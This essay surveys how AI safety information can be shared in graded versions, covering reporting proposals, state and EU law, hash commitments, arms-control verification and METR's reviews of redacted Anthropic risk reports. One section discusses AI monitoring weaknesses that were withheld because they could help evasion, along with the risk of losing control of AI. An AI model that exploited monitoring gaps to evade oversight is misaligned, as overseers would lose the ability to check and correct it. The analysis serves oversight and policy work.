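How much detail an audience gets should depend on what it can use, not on its rank. A senator is more powerful than an outside reviewer but has no use for the attack logs. The maker of the flawed product should get its report at the same time as the agencies, because an agency that also breaks into foreign systems might prefer to leave the flaw unfixed.

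The version sent to the 3,000 water companies is the weakest point because it will leak, so it should include the protective setting along with the make. Each version also needs a date for adding more detail. Once most companies have installed the fix, the maker can publish the flaw and the reviewers can publish their analysis.

AI companies already vary how much detail they share internally. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) describes Anthropic's policy at the time. Ordinary staff got a summary of each capability report without the most sensitive passages, and a smaller group got a nearly complete version. The company would notify the US government if a model needed more than the standard level of protection, and would publish summaries when the model came out.

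### Sorting reports by subject

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to be open with the public unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and to share what they withheld with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. The commitments don't specify what to share, with whom or when, and researchers have proposed several answers.

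*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the subject of information determine who receives it. Only government would receive descriptions of how a company trains and deploys its models, including its data, computing power and upcoming training runs. Government, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results and information about accidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but the general public isn't among the recipients of either kind of information.

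A developer would receive other developers' reports only if it contributed its own. To reassure companies that fear embarrassment, reports could name the company to the government but not to competitors. Kolt and colleagues concede that competitors may still guess the name from the tests described. They also suggest that developers pay a bond at the start and get it back in instalments for reporting in good faith. If reporting were mandatory, the law could protect companies from lawsuits over what they report and punish them for false reports.

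Sorting details by subject is easy for a company's lawyers to apply, but it doesn't reflect how dangerous the details are very well. In the paper's list for biology, an evaluation of a model's laboratory knowledge goes only to government, while the results of "biorisk" tests also go to competitors and outside experts, along with details of how the testers fine-tuned and equipped the model. A test of whether a model can troubleshoot a failed virus experiment fits both entries. Methods for drawing out a dangerous ability are among the most sensitive details, so it seems wrong to share them more widely than the list of training data. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and don't try to define the boundary. One fix would be to share conclusions under the reciprocal scheme and require separate permission to share methods.

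Belfield (2025) points out in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that direct exchanges of commercial secrets between competitors may also raise antitrust concerns. Competitors can reduce the problem by exchanging only what is necessary, or by going through a third party or the government.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose such a go-between for the United States. A "finder" (a developer, government tester or outside researcher) would report a dangerous capability to a coordinator inside the government. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to working groups of agencies, with a lead agency for each type of danger. Those agencies would then study the capability and prepare for it before the public hears of it. In one of their two scenarios, a developer finds before release that its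 model is good at attacking computers, and the government uses the model to strengthen critical infrastructure. In the other, researchers improve an open-source tool for biological design that nobody can withdraw, so governments follow its progress and build up countermeasures gradually.

The idea comes loosely from the handling of software flaws, but a flaw usually has one vendor who can fix it, whereas a capability may threaten thousands of organisations with nothing in common. The coordinator's hardest job would therefore be to identify the defenders.

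The coordinator would also have to handle a large volume of reports. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions lead some companies to report everything for fear of liability, which overwhelms the coordinator, while others keep quiet because they aren't sure the law protects them. The backlog of AI-found software flaws suggests that too many reports is the likelier problem, so the common scale of urgency that O'Brien and colleagues recommend should be in place before any duty to report.

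### Reporting before a model exists

Belfield would have companies start disclosing information before training. A company would state when training will begin and end, how much computing it expects to use, what kinds of data it will use, how capable it expects the model to be, and who will test the model and for how long. Some facts could be given to the public in general terms and to the government in detail. A company could announce that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell only its government which of RAND's five security levels it has reached. The location of the computers is becoming harder to hide, since anyone with satellite images can find a one-gigawatt data centre. For most of the other items, Belfield lists the benefits and drawbacks of disclosure and leaves others to weigh them.

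The most useful part of the proposal is that officials can check a company's statements against each other. Suppose a company declares 90 days of training on 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40% of capacity. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company also declares that the model will take 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it has accounted for only a sixth of the computing, and an official should ask what the rest is for. None of these figures would help an attacker, but rivals could use them to learn about costs and release dates.

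However, a forecast made before training can be badly wrong. Pistillo and Stix, of the testing group Apollo Research, want companies to report what their own tests show as soon as they find it, even before release. They divide a dangerous capability into precursors and sort these into zones by how close they are to a "red line", the level at which risk is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. For hacking, an early zone might contain models that recognise known flaws in small programs, and the last zone before the red line might contain models that break into a defended network with a little human help. Government institutes would receive the reports and protect them more strictly as a capability moved towards the red line, classifying them if necessary. The institutes would exchange reports with counterparts in other countries that could keep them equally safe.

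They cared about timing because the voluntary codes in their survey of 2024 rules asked companies to share information about capabilities, but none required it before release. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and did not publish the model's system card until 8 August.

An early warning of this kind contains little that an attacker could use, so it can be shared more widely than a late one. But a new model can skip zones, as Mythos Preview's sudden jump in hacking ability suggests, and then the first warning is also the most secret. Secrecy also increases as the public has more reason to worry. A zoning scheme therefore needs public announcements, which could be as simple as stating that some model has entered the last zone for hacking.

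Nobody has adopted any of these schemes in full. O'Brien and colleagues built on the reporting rules in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse, resembles the coordinator they proposed but handles software flaws, not capabilities. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange information about threats and capabilities of concern. This is close to the reciprocity that Kolt and colleagues wanted, but without their independent experts. Companies' mandatory duties are in state and European law.

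### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments.

A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must then describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. The developer must also keep the full text for five years. The stated justification helps readers tell whether the developer is worried about misuse or about competitors.

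Other information goes to the state alone. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027 the office is to publish anonymised totals each year, which will give the public much less detail.

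New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed that June would have let the attorney general see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law requires. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the Act much closer to California's law. New York still gives developers less time to report a safety incident, at 72 hours.

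The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess the risks those models pose, and requires officials to protect the trade secrets and security information they receive. A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. Companies that sign give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. They publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose commercial secrets.

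| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version | Framework and model reports, with redactions explained | Broadly similar | Summaries, where needed |
| Government's version | Risk summaries and incident reports | Incident reports | Unredacted framework and model reports, and incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

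The public is likely to see more detail in California than in Europe, though Californian officials see less than European ones. Officials' access matters because noticing an unjustified redaction requires reading both the full and redacted versions. The AI Office can do that routinely, but in California the company keeps the full text, and the attorney general would have to seek it through an investigation. California could copy the European arrangement by having companies deposit the full text with the state, but that would create one more place it could be stolen from.

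Congress could still override both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state statute by order. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a draft federal bill by Anthropic that would have pre-empted much of state law. Because of that pre-emption, Mowshowitz, a critic who supports strong AI regulation, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. If a federal law does replace the state laws, negotiators could easily overlook the duty to explain redactions, even though keeping it would put almost no burden on companies.

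### Committing to a secret with a hash

Readers of every version except the fullest have to trust the author's claims about what was left out. Mathematics and careful engineering can replace some of that trust.

The hashes in Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws work like sealed envelopes that everyone can see. Cryptographers call this a hash commitment. To commit to a secret document, its holder

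1. generates a long random string;
2. joins the string to the document and computes the hash of both, a short code;
3. publishes the code;
4. later reveals the document and the random string, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the codes.

The holder can't find a different document that gives the same code. The random string prevents an attacker from guessing a short secret. Suppose the secret is only the name of a broken algorithm and there are five candidates. Without the string, an attacker could hash all five names and see which one matches the code. With a string of 128 random bits, the attacker would have to try about 2¹²⁸ strings for each name.

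A commitment of this kind would suit December's cryptographic findings. If each company committed to a full description now, outsiders could check years later what each company knew when it made the commitment and whether the two discoveries were the same.

An extension of this idea suits graded disclosure. The author divides a document into passages, hashes each one with its own random string, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one code is left, and publishes that code. A legislator who receives a single passage, its random string and a few neighbouring codes (ten for a document of 1,024 passages) can confirm that the passage belongs to the committed document. Reviewers, legislators and agencies could then each hold different parts and know that nobody had softened a passage for one of them.

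As with the ledger, a matching code doesn't prove that the document is true. Someone could also game the system by secretly committing to both "the model will pass" and "the model will fail", then revealing only the one that turns out to be right. Listing all commitments in one public place guards against this, because the unrevealed ones stay visible.

### Measuring a secret object

In nuclear arms control, an inspector wants to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but the radiation measurements that would prove it would also reveal the warhead's design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on an information barrier to solve this problem. A computer sealed in a box with the detector compares the readings with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

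The owner of the warhead fears that the box records secrets, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show green. One answer is to build ten identical boxes and let the inspector choose one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart. An owner who rigs one box has a 10% chance of going undetected, and an owner who rigs two is certain to be caught.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a scheme that needs no secret computer. If a genuine warhead would produce 300 counts in one detector and 700 in another, the owner secretly preloads the first with 700 and the second with 300. A genuine warhead then brings both to 1,000, so the inspector sees only two equal numbers and learns nothing about the design. A fake that produces 200 counts in the first detector leaves it at 900 instead of 1,000. To stop the owner from choosing a preload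 that suits a fake, the inspector randomly picks which preloaded detectors to use on the suspect object and which to use on a warhead known to be real.

In AI testing, the tester wants to keep the questions secret and the developer wants to keep the model secret. A sealed computer could run the test on the model and report only whether the score passed a threshold. The threshold has to be fixed in advance, because a tester who could change it and ask again could work out the score itself. Seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities, which is enough to find any whole-number score between 0 and 100.

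NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced on 27 March that CAISI would study ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the data, the models or the test questions confidential. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops open-source software for this. Its program PySyft lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing it, according to Executive Gov. Typically, the researcher writes the analysis using made-up data, and the owner checks it, runs it on the real data and releases only the result.

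Results can also leak private data. A researcher who asks for the average score of 100 hospitals and then of 99 of them can calculate the hundredth hospital's score, so the data owner has to consider each question together with the earlier ones. The agreement is for research, and NIST lists effects on workforce and productivity among the things it should help measure. The agreement doesn't yet give the government a way to test a dangerous model that the government isn't allowed to hold.

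### When the public version misleads

The best recent evidence on redaction comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and has read both the private and public versions of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, which they attributed mainly to the limits of the models' abilities. But examples omitted from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

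The redactions did not change the verdict, but they changed the reasons given for it. This matters because a verdict based on a model's limited ability no longer holds when the next model is more capable, and a reader of the public version would not have known to check for this.

Even an honest editor who removes dangerous details from a company's report will remove more bad news than good, because a description of how monitoring failed would help someone evade it. Suppose the report contains 20 examples, and monitoring worked in 12 of them. If the editor cuts six of the eight failures for safety, readers see 12 successes out of 14, or 86%, when the true figure is 60%. The company can correct this without restoring any examples by stating that it removed six and that all six were failures.

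Redaction can also hide how uncertain an estimate is, even though a margin of error is clearly a property and disclosing it does not help an attacker. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may have been true, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the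 catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The heaviest redactions came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason concerns competition rather than misuse, but the two are hard to separate here because information that speeds up AI research would also make the dangers arrive sooner.

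METR's answer to this problem is worth copying. It had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* said in one sentence, covering four companies, that nothing redacted had been important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. Readers therefore know how far they can rely on each document. Neither California nor the EU requires companies to give readers this information.

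### Reviewers who need to be invited back

A reviewer who depends on the company under review may soften the findings. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues reported that it made no redactions and that its comments did not change their conclusions. In the November assessment, METR accepted a narrower restriction that let the company remove non-public information, and the company used it heavily. The contract terms alone are therefore a poor guide to how much information was withheld from readers.

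METR took no payment for the November work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. Access is probably a bigger worry than money, because hardly anyone else gets this much and the company decides who gets it next time. Even an unused veto can influence what a reviewer chooses to write. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that this hasn't silenced it, but outsiders can't see what a reviewer chose to leave out.

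Under the federation's proposal, assessors would come from defence-funded research centres, so they would no longer depend on developers but would still depend on the government. A law would go further if it gave reviewers a right of access and let someone other than the company choose them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection to private review, which applies even if the reviewers are perfectly independent. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because everyone agrees on the rules of accounting, but there is no settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of an AI system, and companies don't make standard claims about it that a reviewer could confirm or refute. Cotra argues that nobody can develop those standards while outsiders see only experts' judgements and not the evidence behind them. Private review works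 best in fields such as software security, where specialists already agree on what counts as a flaw. In newer fields, officials should lean towards letting more researchers see the evidence, even if this gives rivals some help.

### Leaks as the circle widens

If each person who holds a document has a 0.5% chance a year of leaking or losing it, the yearly chance that at least one person does so is about 2.5% for five reviewers, about 22% for 50 legislators and staff, and about 92% for 500 engineers at water companies. The draft bill that Mowshowitz discusses leaked, even though it contained only proposed legislation. Officials should decide how much detail to give an audience based on its size as well as its needs, which is why the legislators in the imagined case don't learn the make of the controller.

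Small differences between copies, such as a changed word or a rounded number, can reveal who leaked a copy. They deter careless insiders more than spies, who can paraphrase. Altered copies also no longer match the committed hash, so the author has to put the marks outside the committed text.

People can combine graded versions with each other or with public records to work out details that no single source reveals. In the imagined case, the legislators' version might break down the exposed companies by region. If 400 of them are in one region and almost none are in another, anyone who looks up which controllers the two regions bought can work out the make. An official who clears each version separately will miss this, so whoever approves a version should check it against all the others and the public record.
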